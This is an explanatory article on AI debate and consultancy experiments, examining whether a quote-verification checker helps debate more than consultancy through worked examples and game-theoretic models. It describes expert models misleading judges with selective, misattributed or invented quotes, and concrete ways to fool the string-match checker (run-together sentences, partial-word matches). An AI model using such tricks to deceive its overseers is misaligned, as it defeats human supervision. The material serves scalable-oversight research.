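# Quote Verification in AI Debate Experiments: Does Checked Evidence Help Debate More Than Consultancy?

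## Hidden stories, two protocols and the question about checked quotes

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. A person asks such a system a hard question and gets a fluent answer, but has no independent way to tell whether it is true. The system may be wrong, or its training may have rewarded answers that people like over correct ones. Asking for reasons is only a partial help, because the system also picks which reasons to give. So researchers look for procedures that lead a less informed judge to the truth even when the experts advising them may mislead.

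In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Testing this requires questions whose answers the experimenters know and the experts can find, but the judge cannot look up. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) created such questions by hiding a story from the judge. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, the judge saw only what they wrote, and software highlighted the quotes that really occurred in the text. The study compared debate with a baseline they introduced, consultancy, in which the judge interacts with one expert instead of two. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then ran the comparison on a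 larger scale, with language models as the experts.

The main results of both studies measure how far debate beats consultancy with the quote checker (the highlighting software) running. To find out whether the checker contributes to debate's advantage, researchers need to run both protocols again without it, which few have done.

### The questions

Both groups took their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts, which average a little over 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). About three quarters of the texts are fiction from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction. Hired writers read a whole text, wrote ten four-option questions about it, and earned bonuses for questions that were hard but fair.

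Two groups of annotators then tried the questions. The timed group had 40 seconds with the text, enough to skim or search for a keyword, and five more seconds to choose an answer. The untimed group read the whole text first. After each question, they also rated whether it had a single best answer, how much of the text was needed to answer it, and which wrong option was the most tempting (the "best distractor"). Questions that most timed annotators got wrong form a subset called HARD, about half of the dataset. In a sample of questions, the vote of three new readers without a time limit matched the answer key on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the HARD ones.

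Both debate teams filtered the questions further. Michael and colleagues kept HARD questions about Gutenberg stories that every untimed annotator had answered correctly. They dropped questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, since a single quote from either debater might settle those. Khan and colleagues similarly required every untimed annotator to call the question answerable and unambiguous, and the question writer's own answer to agree with the key. Both teams then cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the best distractor. For the trials with human judges, Khan's team read each remaining pair and removed questions that no longer made sense, such as those with an "all of the above" option.

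The remaining questions suit the purpose fairly well. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55% for each answer, so the judge's later beliefs came almost entirely from the experts. But in Khan and colleagues' trials, people who saw only the question and the two answers picked correctly 60% of the time, which means the wording hints at the answer. The answer key also has errors. Michael and colleagues estimated from debaters' ratings of the questions that even a judge with full knowledge would agree with the key only about 92.5% of the time.

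The choice of the best distractor as the wrong answer matters for quote checking. Khan and colleagues recommend it because a long story offers many quotes that make such an answer look true, whereas a model defending a weaker wrong answer tends to concede. The filters therefore favour questions on which an expert can find genuine quotes for the wrong side.

### One question, two protocols

One question from Khan and colleagues' human trials is about who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters of a story. In both answers, she is the friend and neighbour of a character named Eddie and joins him on a hike. In the correct answer, they go prospecting and find no trace of radioactivity but enjoy a lunch together, while in the distractor he teaches her all about isotopes.

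In the debate, two copies of a language model have the whole story and each defend one answer. Their instructions are the same apart from the assigned answer, and do not indicate which answer is correct. The debate lasts three rounds of up to 150 words per debater. Both write at the same time, so each can read the opponent's earlier rounds but not the current one. Each also plans its argument in a private scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge can see. The judge gets the question, the two answers and the arguments, with the checker's marks on the quotes.

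In round one, the debater with the correct answer quotes lines about the pair searching for most of the forenoon and then eating their sandwiches. The other debater quotes Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive inside an atomic pile, and claims he says this on the hike. At this point, both accounts are plausible and include quotes. In round two, the first debater, having read the opponent's opening, objects that the isotope talk takes place at dinner after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. The opponent, who has not yet seen this objection, adds more of Eddie's physics. In round three, the first debater mostly repeats its case, while the opponent now says the timing is irrelevant and relies on a dream about uranium that Eddie described to Teena. The human judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence because the isotope conversation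 seemed to take place at dinner.

Khan and colleagues remark that a lone consultant could easily have found convincing quotes for either answer here. The following invented consultancy shows how that might happen under their rules. One model has the whole story and must defend the isotope answer. It may write 300 words per round, so that the judge reads at most 900 words in either protocol, and the judge may ask it a question between rounds.

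In round one, the invented consultant describes the hike and quotes Eddie on the atomic pile. The judge asks whether Eddie says this during the hike. In round two, the consultant quotes a line that places the two of them in the hills, adds a second physics passage, and leaves out the dinner. The judge asks what else they did that day. In round three, the consultant admits to the uranium search and the sandwiches but claims that the lesson happened at the same time. The judge then has to decide. The checker could mark every quote in this exchange as verified, because it compares strings and does not check which scene they come from. The mother's question at dinner would settle the matter, but only the consultant can quote it, and the consultant has been told to win the argument for the other side. To get past this selective quotation, the judge would have to suspect that a dinner scene exists.

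In Khan and colleagues' "static" trials, a language model questioned the consultant and a human read the finished transcript. In the "interactive" trials, the human asked the questions. Michael and colleagues mainly used people as experts, many of them from a university debating team. Their judge spoke in every round, gave a probability that the experts could see, and chose when to stop, though each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotes, and a consultant got double both limits. Both groups gave the two protocols the same total length limits per round, so a judge in debate does not do better just because two experts can write more than one.

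### Why the consultant is wrong half the time

Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce outputs that rate well. If the raters cannot tell true answers from plausible ones, the model learns to sound truthful. A consultant told to defend a wrong answer produces this failure on purpose. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use has the same structure as consultancy when a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

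The exact half has a more technical purpose. A debate always contains one right and one wrong expert, so the judge starts from even odds. If a consultant were right nine times in ten, a judge could score 90% by agreeing every time without reading a word. With an even split, blind agreement scores 50%, the same as a coin. For the same reason consultancy accuracy is the average of two figures:

C = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant is right + accuracy when the consultant is wrong)

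A hypothetical judge who accepts 90% of correct consultants and rejects 55% of incorrect ones would have a C of 72.5%, an average that doesn't show the 35-point gap between the two rates. With language-model judges, Khan and colleagues had consultants argue for both the correct and the incorrect answer on every question. With human judges, they chose the consultant's side at random for each transcript, then averaged the means for the two sides. If each judge had instead seen a fixed split of the two sides, one who had agreed with several consultants in a row could have inferred that a dishonest one was due.

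One objection is that the baseline is unfairly weak because, as Michael and colleagues concede, real assistants are not wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also cites a critique of using this kind of consultancy as a benchmark. An alternative is open consultancy, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) includes it, and its judges scored high when the consultant had chosen correctly and low when it had not. Overall accuracy in open consultancy therefore rises with how often the expert chooses correctly, even if the judge gets no better at catching errors. This makes it a reasonable measure of how useful an honest assistant is, but a poor measure of how well a judge resists a misleading assistant. Accuracies from open and assigned consultancy should not be subtracted from one another.

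Debate differs from consultancy in that a second expert presents evidence for the other answer and also rebuts the first expert. Double consultancy is a different baseline that separates these two effects, because the judge reads a one-sided case for each answer with no rebuttal between them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses the gap between debate and double consultancy to measure how much rebuttal contributes.

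### Debate advantage and verification asymmetry

Let D be judge accuracy in debate and C judge accuracy in consultancy, with a subscript for whether the quote checker is on or off. The debate advantage is D − C, for whichever setting of the checker the experimenters used. The verification asymmetry is the change in that advantage when the checker comes on:

(D_on − C_on) − (D_off − C_off)

Regrouping the same four numbers gives (D_on − D_off) − (C_on − C_off), the checker's benefit to debate minus its benefit to consultancy. A positive value means checking helps debate more than consultancy.

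The next table holds four invented cases, in percent and percentage points. All four have the same accuracies with the checker on.

| Invented case | D_on | C_on | D_off | C_off | Advantage, on | Advantage, off | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker helps both equally | 85 | 70 | 75 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Checker helps neither | 85 | 70 | 85 | 70 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Checker helps debate more | 85 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 15 | 5 | +10 |
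| Checker helps consultancy more | 85 | 70 | 80 | 55 | 15 | 25 | −10 |

In an experiment that always leaves the checker on, debate's advantage would be 15 points in every row, so the results could not distinguish the rows. In the top row, the checker has a large effect, but it adds the same ten points to each protocol and so does not contribute to debate's lead.

Such a case is plausible. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate's lead on QuALITY weakens when the judge can read the passage, and takes this as a sign that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence. Two opposed experts may quote passages that a single expert would have left out, whether or not software marks the quotes. However, Khan and colleagues expect that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent an alternative story that the judge could not expose. If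 that reduced both protocols to guessing, D_off and C_off would both be 50, and the asymmetry would equal the entire debate advantage.

Experimenters can turn off quote checking by keeping the quotes and removing only the verification marks, or by forbidding quotes altogether. Forbidding quotes removes the evidence as well as the check, so a drop in accuracy can't be attributed to losing the check alone.

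Noise is also a problem. With 400 independent judgements in each condition and accuracies near 75%, the standard error is about 2 points for one accuracy, 3 for a debate advantage and more than 4 for the asymmetry. A true asymmetry of 5 points would therefore be hard to distinguish from zero, though using the same questions in all four conditions would usually reduce the noise.

Most kinds of evidence provide only some of these four quantities. Theory provides none of them, only reasons to expect the asymmetry to be positive, zero or negative. Comparisons that keep the checker on provide D_on and C_on, and hence a debate advantage. Transcript analyses add no accuracies, but they show why D_on and C_on fall short of perfect and whether marking quotes could prevent the errors. Removal experiments can provide all four quantities if they include consultancy as well as debate. Khan and colleagues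 did this for both protocols, with a language model as judge, by removing the quotes entirely. Experiments with faulty checking give values somewhere between on and off, and one that tests only debate gives no values for consultancy. Studies on other tasks, such as mathematics or coding, provide a D and a C under different evidence or none. These can suggest what D_off and C_off might be, but subtracting them from the QuALITY figures would not measure the asymmetry, because the questions differ as well as the checking.

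## How a quote checker works and what it certifies

The quote checker is a simple search tool, but research teams' versions differ in how they limit quoting and in the marks they use. These details matter for the verification asymmetry because they determine what an experimenter removes by turning the checker off.

### The string match

Khan and colleagues describe their checker step by step:

1. The expert, a language model, writes an argument and puts tags named `quote` around each string it copies from the story.
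2. The software separates the argument from the private scratchpad and picks out the tagged strings.
3. It converts each string and the whole story to lower case and strips the punctuation from both.
4. It searches the story for the string. Only a direct match counts, so the words must be the same, in the same order, with none missing in between.
5. If the search succeeds, the software puts the quote in `v_quote` tags, which mean "verified". If it fails, the quote goes into `u_quote` tags, which mean "unverified".

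If the expert uses ordinary quotation marks without tags, the software skips the quote and the judge sees it unmarked.

Another question from the human trials shows how this works. It asks what a character named Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, the narrator asks Paul what he is doing on Earth, and Paul says he is researching for a meat trust. "Humanoid flesh is considered quite a delicacy," he explains, and asks the narrator the same question. The narrator replies, "Scouting the place for thrill tourists." The correct answer is that Paul wants a source of protein, and the distractor is that he is scouting locations for tourists. Here are four quotes that an expert might tag:

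| Type of quote | What the expert writes | String the software looks for | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quote | "Humanoid flesh is considered quite a delicacy." | humanoid flesh is considered quite a delicacy | Verified |
| Paraphrase | "Human meat is a luxury for us." | human meat is a luxury for us | Unverified |
| One word dropped | "Humanoid flesh is considered a delicacy." | humanoid flesh is considered a delicacy | Unverified |
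| Genuine sentence out of context | Paul says he is "scouting the place for thrill tourists". | scouting the place for thrill tourists | Verified |

The paraphrase and the shortened quote are both close to what Paul says, but they get the same mark as a completely made-up quote. The quote in the last row attributes the narrator's words to Paul, yet it gets the same mark as the exact quote. The paraphrase and the shortened quote are invented for illustration, while the other two come from the debate. The debater with the correct answer used the exact quote in all three rounds, and the debater defending the distractor used the misattributed quote just as often.

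Khan and colleagues analysed their transcripts with a finer measure that separated small misquotations from invented quotes. They compared the short word sequences in each quote with those in the story, and counted a quote as fake if it was more than seven words long and had no similarity to the story. The judges did not have this measure and saw only whether a quote had passed the checker. GPT-4-Turbo, the expert in the main experiments, produced mostly verified quotes and fewer fake ones than Claude or GPT-3.5-Turbo.

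### What judges and experts see

In the study by Michael and colleagues, the interface highlights "certified" quotes in yellow so that the judge knows they are verbatim. A quota on quoted text limits two debaters together to revealing at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. The team chose its length limits after pilots in which people did not always use the full length allowed by longer limits, and shorter limits sometimes made it hard to build a coherent argument. In the experiment, the two human debaters together quoted an average of 362 new characters per round, and human consultants quoted 402.

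The judge also has a side panel that lists all the quotes so far in the order they occur in the story, which gives some context. In the debate about Teena's hike, for example, the panel would have placed Eddie's lecture on isotopes after the line about going home, assuming the story tells these events in order. In feedback sessions, participants also recommended that judges of consultancies ask the consultant to expand particular quotes, citing them by line number. The judge then sees the surrounding text only if the consultant cooperates.

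Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, described a quote checker for language-model debaters at the AI company Anthropic. The judge, also a model, had instructions to trust only verified quotes, not text in ordinary quotation marks. Debaters had no limit on how much they could quote, so they could in principle reveal the whole story, which was meant to be hidden from the judge. The researchers watched for this while training the debaters with reinforcement learning and would have penalised a sharp rise in quoting, but the amount stayed roughly constant.

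Khan and colleagues built a similar tool but limited the length of the whole argument instead of the quotes. Their language-model judges read the tags as text, while their human judges saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow. In the other study with human judges, yellow marked verified quotes. In the prompt for model judges, Khan and colleagues explained the tags and warned against trusting unverified or untagged quotes. They also suggested that a model questioning the experts between rounds point out unverified quotes.

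The experts also learn from their prompt that an external fact checker will look for a direct string match, that the resulting tags will appear in later rounds, and that the judge will deduct points for unverified quotes. An expert therefore has a reason to copy accurately, but it finds out that a quote has failed only after submitting it. It can correct the quote in the next round, but the correction uses some of the words it is allowed in that round.

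The instructions for debaters and consultants differ in more than the number of experts. Debaters are told that they can earn points by showing that an opponent's quotes are misleading, and that they should point out when the opponent offers no direct quotes. The consultant prompt omits these lines because a consultant has no opponent. It does include advice to choose quotes that support the consultant's own side more than the other, and a reminder that winning matters more than "absolute honesty". Among debaters, only those in the interactive version get the same advice. Static debate and consultancy therefore also differ slightly in how strongly their prompts encourage one-sided quoting.

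The checker also affects which arguments the judge reads. The main experiments use best-of-N sampling, in which an expert writes 16 candidate arguments and a second model, the preference model, picks the most persuasive. The software checks the quotes in every candidate before the preference model rates it, and the preference model receives the same warning about unverified quotes as the judge. A candidate with an invented quote will therefore tend to lose to one with real evidence, and the judge may never see the invented quote.

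The checker can therefore be turned off in several ways. Deleting the marks from finished transcripts hides the results of the check from the judge, but the experts still wrote those arguments expecting a check, and the preference model still chose them using the marks. Removing the checker before the experts write anything would also remove the deterrent against inventing quotes and the marks' effect on which arguments are chosen. If the checker mainly works by discouraging invention, deleting the marks afterwards will make it look less useful than it is.

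*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* applies this approach to other texts. Besides QuALITY, its tasks with a hidden article include BoolQ, which has shorter articles, and a version of the difficult science benchmark GPQA in which the article explains the answer. Debaters and judges can both use a tool that checks whether a passage is in the article. The study bases its prompts on those of Khan and colleagues wherever possible.

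### What a verified mark certifies

A verified mark means that the quoted string occurs somewhere in the hidden passage, ignoring differences in capitalization and punctuation. Without it, a judge who cannot read the passage would have to take every quote on trust. The mark does not show whether the quote is relevant, what its context is, what the expert has left out, or whether the expert's conclusion follows.

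A quote can be genuine and still give no reason to prefer one answer. In one consultancy that Khan and colleagues reproduce, the question is why nobody in a town knows a man called Haron Gorka. The correct answer is that he is an interstellar visitor, but the consultant argues that he is using a fake name. The consultant quotes a post office worker who has never heard of any Haron Gorka. The worker would probably say this whichever answer was correct, so verifying the quote should hardly change the judge's mind.

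The Tangier debate shows how a genuine quote can mislead without its context. Both debaters quoted the story accurately but disagreed about who was speaking. The judge noticed that neither had supplied an attribution such as "said Paul", but leaned towards the wrong answer with 55% confidence, partly because the interface had highlighted the whole tourist quote. The highlighting confirmed that someone in the story says these words, which nobody disputed, but not that the speaker was Paul.

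The missing evidence was in the same passage. Just before Paul's answer, the narrator writes "I asked him", so a quote running from those words into the answer would have shown that Paul was the one with the meat trust. Neither debater included those words. The checker marks only the quotes it receives, so it cannot alert the judge to a decisive line that an expert has left out, whether by mistake or on purpose.

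An expert can also draw a false conclusion from a quote that is genuine, relevant and in context. In another consultancy, the question was why a man named Conners was upset with his colleague Bridges, and the consultant had to argue that a senator had "chewed out" Conners. It gave a verified quote in which Conners complains that Bridges got a senator's secretary drunk to obtain information, and inferred that the senator must have reprimanded Conners. The human judge first asked for text that mentions a senator. When asked next whether the story contains an actual confrontation with one, the consultant conceded that the text did not specify a direct confrontation, and the judge rejected its answer with 85% confidence.

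The judge or, in a debate, the opponent therefore has to check relevance, context and inference. An automatic tool for this would have to interpret the story and the argument, and the judge would have to trust its interpretation. These experiments try to avoid that kind of trust. A string match only compares text, so the judge can rely on it without relying on another model's judgement.

### False rejections and false acceptances

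Even at this limited task, a checker can make two kinds of error. In a false rejection, it fails to verify a faithful quote from the story. In a false acceptance, it verifies words that do not appear in the story as quoted. The narrator's line in the Tangier debate is not a false acceptance, because the words are in the story but the debater misattributes them.

A quote checker can wrongly reject a quote over small differences in form. An expert may forget the tags or use them incorrectly, a fault Khan and colleagues noticed when reading transcripts. It may also shorten a sentence with an ellipsis, as the consultant in the Haron Gorka case did with a line about the police. Stripping the punctuation removes the dots but does not restore the missing words, so the match fails even if the cut was harmless. The match also fails if an expert silently corrects a misprint in the story.

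Dashes are less predictable. The tourist speech contains the words "conflicts—all". If the software deletes the dash, they become "conflictsall", and a quote in which the expert typed a comma and a space instead of the dash won't match. But deleting the hyphen from the story's "inter-tribal" lets it match "intertribal".

Khan and colleagues took some steps that reduce false rejections. In some of their experiments, a critic model with access to the story comments on a draft argument before the judge sees it. They instruct the critic to point out unverified quotes and the expert to adjust them to match the text exactly. If the software cuts off an argument at the word limit in the middle of a quote, it also adds a closing tag so that the remaining part is still checked. This allows a genuine quote to be verified, but the judge may then see a verified mark on half a sentence whose other half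 changed its meaning.

Normalisation can cause false acceptances because it discards information. Without punctuation, a question and a statement can look the same, so "He stole the map?" in a story would verify "He stole the map." in an argument. Sentences can also run together. In the Tangier passage, Paul's "How about you?" comes directly before the narrator's reply about tourists. If the software treats a line break as a space, an expert could tag "How about you scouting the place for thrill tourists?" and have it marked as verified, though nobody in the story makes that proposal.

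A plain string search may also match parts of words. If a story describes a planet where it is "impossible to survive", software that does not check where words begin would verify the quote "possible to survive", which means the opposite of the original. Very short quotes can also be misused. An expert could invent a scene in which a character turns down a bribe and quote the words "he refused". The quote would pass if those words occur anywhere in the story, and the mark does not show where the software found them.

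Changing the matching rule to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other. A rule that allowed one missing word would accept the shortened quote about humanoid flesh, but also a sentence from which the expert had dropped "not". A rule that compared punctuation would catch the run-together question, but would also reject quotes with a misplaced comma. With the direct match, false rejections are probably more common than false acceptances, because one copying slip is enough to cause a false rejection, while a false acceptance requires a coincidence in the text or an expert who deliberately exploits the rule.

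## Theory: why checked evidence might help two opposed experts more than one

A string match verifies the same thing about a quote whether one expert writes or two. If the quote checker helps debate more than consultancy, the difference must come from what the experts do once they can no longer pass off invented quotes as real.

### The argument for asymmetry

Khan and colleagues provide half of the argument when they limit their results to settings where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, they write, a debater with the wrong answer could "simply create an alternative narrative in which their answer is correct", and a judge who cannot read the story could not tell. They therefore expect useful forms of debate to rely on checkable evidence, such as quotes from trusted sources, simulators for mathematical arguments, or experimental data for physics.

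In the debate about Teena's hike, for example, the debater defending the isotope answer could have invented a line in which Eddie lectures her on the trail. The opponent would call this line a fake and quote the mother's question at dinner. The first debater would then call the dinner quote a fake too, and the judge would have no way to choose between the two incompatible scenes. With the checker on, the judge would see the trail line marked as unverified and the mother's question marked as verified.

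So far, this suggests only that debate needs checking. A lone consultant can invent a trail scene just as easily, so the checker might help both protocols equally. But a dishonest expert who can no longer invent quotes can still choose them selectively. The consultant can still quote Eddie's genuine physics lecture and has no reason to mention the dinner, while an opponent in a debate can win by mentioning it. Khan and colleagues note that when a judge's questions to a consultant bring out no contrary evidence, it is very hard to know whether the consultant is honest and has none to show or is dishonest and hiding it.

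On this view, D_off and C_off should both be close to 50%. Checking should raise debate accuracy a lot and consultancy accuracy only a little, so the verification asymmetry should be positive.

### The argument against

Debaters have read the story, so they can recognize an opponent's invented quotes and tell the judge. The checker might therefore partly duplicate the opponent's work in a debate. A consultant has no opponent, so in consultancy only the checker can expose invented quotes to the judge. In that case consultancy would gain more from checking, and the asymmetry would be negative.

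This depends on whether the judge can tell a true accusation of forgery from a false one. Either side can accuse the other, truthfully or not, so an accusation alone is weak evidence. An opponent can do better by attacking the details. An invented line has to agree with the genuine ones about who is present and what has already happened, and the opponent can ask for the sentence that comes before it. But the lying debater can invent that sentence too, and can use the whole story to keep it consistent. Without a checker, lying is therefore likely to be harder than refuting a lie only if invented scenes tend to become inconsistent within a few rounds of argument.

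The claim that checking helps consultancy more also has a weakness, because a checker exposes only consultants who invent quotes. If genuine quotes make the wrong answer look right, a consultant can use those, and the checker will verify them all. Both research teams chose the most tempting wrong answer for each question, which makes such quotes easier to find. With a weaker wrong answer, a dishonest consultant might have no genuine quotes to offer, and even a trusting judge could notice that. The claim is therefore more convincing for weak wrong answers than for the ones in these experiments.

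### Talk that nobody can verify

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a similar situation that economists now call cheap talk, in which an informed sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver cannot verify it. In equilibrium, where neither party could do better by changing strategy alone, conflicting interests typically prevent full communication, though some information can get through if those interests partly overlap.

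A consultant's interests do not overlap with the judge's in this way, because the consultant wants the judge to accept the assigned answer whether or not it is true. If a speech would persuade the judge, consultants with right and wrong answers would both give it, so the judge would learn nothing from it and C_off would be 50%.

A similar argument applies to two experts. Suppose the judge follows a fixed rule for choosing an answer from the transcript. If the story doesn't limit what the experts can say, they can make the same speeches whether answer A is true or false, and each wants the judge to pick the same answer in both cases. With best play on both sides, answer A therefore has the same chance of winning, *v*, in both cases. Since A is true half the time, the judge is right with probability *v*/2 + (1 − *v*)/2, which is 1/2 for any *v*. So D_off would also be 50%.

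*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same baseline in a formal model, but for a different reason. The judge in that model chooses at random between two conflicting answers when it has no ability to solve the task. A QuALITY judge may reason well and still have to guess, because it cannot see the story.

*Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) reports experiments in which competing experts addressed jurors. Contrary to game-theoretic predictions, competition led the experts to tell the truth often enough for jurors to improve their decisions. However, *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) found that competing testimony by itself did not help unsophisticated subjects behave like sophisticated ones.

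Theory allows for some truth-telling if lying carries a penalty. In *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021), two perfectly informed senders with conflicting interests can misreport, but the penalty grows with the size of the lie. Under modest assumptions about the receiver's beliefs, there is essentially one equilibrium, in which the receiver learns part of the information. Language models may behave as if they faced such a penalty, since, as Khan and colleagues note, their training gives them a propensity for honesty. The prediction that D_off is 50% therefore applies to experts who invent freely, and today's models could well score higher without a checker. The same reluctance to lie could also raise C_off, so it does not settle the sign of the asymmetry.

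### What a judge can learn from silence

The quote checker turns claims that can't be checked into what economists call verifiable disclosure, where a party can hide evidence but not falsify it. Even one self-interested party may then reveal everything. Suppose a used-car seller can hide but not alter an inspection certificate that grades the car from 1 (worst) to 3 (best). A seller with a 3 shows it. Buyers then know that a hidden certificate must be a 1 or a 2, so a seller with a 2 gains by showing it too. Only sellers with a 1 still hide theirs, so buyers correctly infer that a hidden certificate is a 1.

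Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition among interested parties may not be necessary to bring out all the relevant information if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows enough about the subject and the parties' preferences. If the decision maker lacks these strengths, competition is not generally sufficient. But it can reduce or even eliminate the need for both sophistication and prior knowledge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, and debaters defending opposite answers have directly opposed interests.

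In a consultancy, a fully sceptical judge would reason like the car buyer: "If this answer were right, the story would probably contain a line that proves it, and the consultant would have shown me that line. I haven't seen one, so I reject the answer." Such a judge can learn from evidence that a single expert fails to show. But the judge must know what the consultant wants, what evidence the story would contain if the answer were right, and whether the consultant would have found it. The judge knows the first from the rules of the protocol, but the other two are difficult to estimate without seeing the story.

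A credulous judge accepts an answer if the quotes shown support it, without asking what is missing. This judge needs a rival expert to show the missing quotes. *Strategic Argumentation* models a lone expert who cannot lie but can choose which arguments to present, like an academic author who would not fabricate results but might report them selectively.

Another way to deal with selective quotation is to stop the expert from choosing what gets checked. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a conference organiser checking a schedule for conflicts. If the organiser checks one of the schedule's J requirements at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J, whatever the language model says in its defence. Repeating the check makes a false claim less likely to survive, but if the checker sometimes errs, a true claim also becomes more likely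 to fail. A quote checker offers no such guarantee in consultancy, because the consultant picks the quotes and can support a false answer with quotes that all pass. In laboratory games where only one part of a two-part message could be verified, *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2018) found significant differences depending on whether the sender or the receiver chose that part.

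Even weak checking might be enough when the experts are opposed. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, asked how much speakers must be able to prove for an uninformed decision maker to reach the correct conclusion. They found that "surprisingly little provability is needed" when the decision maker knows only that the speakers have conflicting preferences. This supports the idea that checked quotes help debate more than consultancy, since a string match proves very little. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from having some checking, with better checking adding less.

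### Who has to prove what

Opposed experts may have an advantage even with a fully sceptical judge. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared a procedure where two opposing parties present their cases with one where the arbitrator investigates alone. He found the adversarial procedure strictly superior, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can use the burden of proof. When neither party has conclusive evidence, the arbitrator can still learn something by deciding in advance which party ought to have had it.

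An invented example with quotes shows how this could work. Answer A is that something happened in the story, and answer B is that it did not. Each is true half the time. If A is true, its defender can find a decisive quote 80% of the time. If B is true, its defender finds one only 20% of the time, because it is hard to prove by quotation that something did not happen. A judge who flips a coin whenever neither debater has a decisive quote will be right 75% of the time. A judge who rules for B in those cases will be right 90% of the time, because A's defender would probably have found a quote if A were true.

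Now suppose the same judge hears a single consultant, who defends A half the time and B half the time. The judge's best rule is to reject any answer that comes without a decisive quote, but this gives only 75% accuracy. The judge is right 90% of the time when the consultant defends A, but only 60% when the consultant defends B, because B's defender usually has no decisive quote even if B is true, and the judge cannot see whether A's defender would have had one. In this example, debate beats consultancy by 15 points although the judge reasons perfectly in both.

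Shin's theorem compares two advocates with a neutral investigator, not with a consultant, who is an advocate without an opponent. Not all models favour advocates over investigators. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) finds that neither regime dominates. In its model, the adversarial decision depends on the difference between the most favourable pieces of evidence that each party produces, while the neutral investigator uses the average of a sample. Comparing only the best evidence can also mislead a debate judge. If a story contains forty lines that suggest one answer and a single striking line that suggests the other, and each debater shows only the best line available, the judge doesn't learn that one side had thirty-nine more.

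### A small model of the two protocols

The following model is an invented illustration of the argument for asymmetry. It does not come from any of the papers.

Each question has one decisive quote, which proves the correct answer to any judge who sees it and knows it is genuine. An expert defending the correct answer finds and shows this quote with probability r. An expert defending the wrong answer has no genuine quote of this kind, but could invent one. A share s of the judges are sceptical and reject a consultant who does not show a verified decisive quote. The rest are credulous and accept whatever a consultant argues.

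With a perfect checker, the judge of a debate is certain to be right if the decisive quote appears, and otherwise flips a coin:

D_on = r + (1 − r)/2 = 1/2 + r/2

In consultancy, credulous judges are right half the time, because the consultant is. Sceptical judges accept a correct consultant with probability r and always reject an incorrect one, so their accuracy is (r + 1)/2. Averaging over all judges gives:

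C_on = (1 − s)/2 + s(1 + r)/2 = 1/2 + sr/2

Without a checker, both experts in a debate can display a "decisive" quote, and a consultant can always produce one for the sceptical judges, so D_off and C_off are both 1/2. With the checker on, the debate advantage is (1 − s)r/2. Because there is no advantage with the checker off, the verification asymmetry is also (1 − s)r/2.

Here are the results for r = 0.6:

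| Checker | Share of sceptical judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Any | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Perfect | 0 | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Perfect | 0.2 | 80% | 56% | 24 points |
| Perfect | 1 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

The last row is the case where Milgrom and Roberts find competition unnecessary. If all the judges are sceptical, checking adds 30 points to both protocols. Scepticism is also the rational policy here. When a consultant shows no decisive quote, the answer is correct with probability (1 − r)/(2 − r), about 29% for r = 0.6. But if r were 0.1, the probability would be 47%, and a judge with even a slight tendency to trust the consultant would accept the answer.

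The 56% for consultancy also combines two very different accuracy rates. With s = 0.2, judges reach the right answer with 92% of correct consultants but only 20% of incorrect ones. The human judges also do worse with incorrect consultants, but they can question them, which isn't part of the model.

The most important of the assumptions behind this result is that accuracy without a checker is 50% in both protocols. Suppose instead that, without a checker, an opponent's challenges let the judge identify the honest side in a fraction c of debates, all of which the decisive quote would also have settled, and that the judge flips a coin in the rest. D_off is then 1/2 + c/2, and the asymmetry is ((1 − s)r − c)/2. With r = 0.6 and s = 0.2, the asymmetry falls from 24 points at c = 0 to 9 points at c = 0.3, disappears at c = 0.48, and becomes −6 points at c = 0.6. The debate advantage with the checker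 on is 24 points in all of these cases. Which of the two arguments is right therefore depends largely on the size of c.

Another assumption is that the judge recognises a decisive quote and that no genuine quote can wrongly appear decisive. The Tangier debate violates this assumption because the line about thrill tourists was genuine but pointed to the wrong answer. If such quotes are common, D_on will be lower than the model predicts, though an opponent can still try to supply the missing context.

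In the model, r also has the same value in both protocols. But r might be higher in debate than in consultancy, because a correct debater reads the opponent's case and can look for the quote that refutes it, as happened with the dinner scene. If r is not higher in debate, rebuttal has no effect in the model, and double consultancy would be exactly as accurate as debate because the honest side would show the decisive quote either way.

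### When the checker makes mistakes

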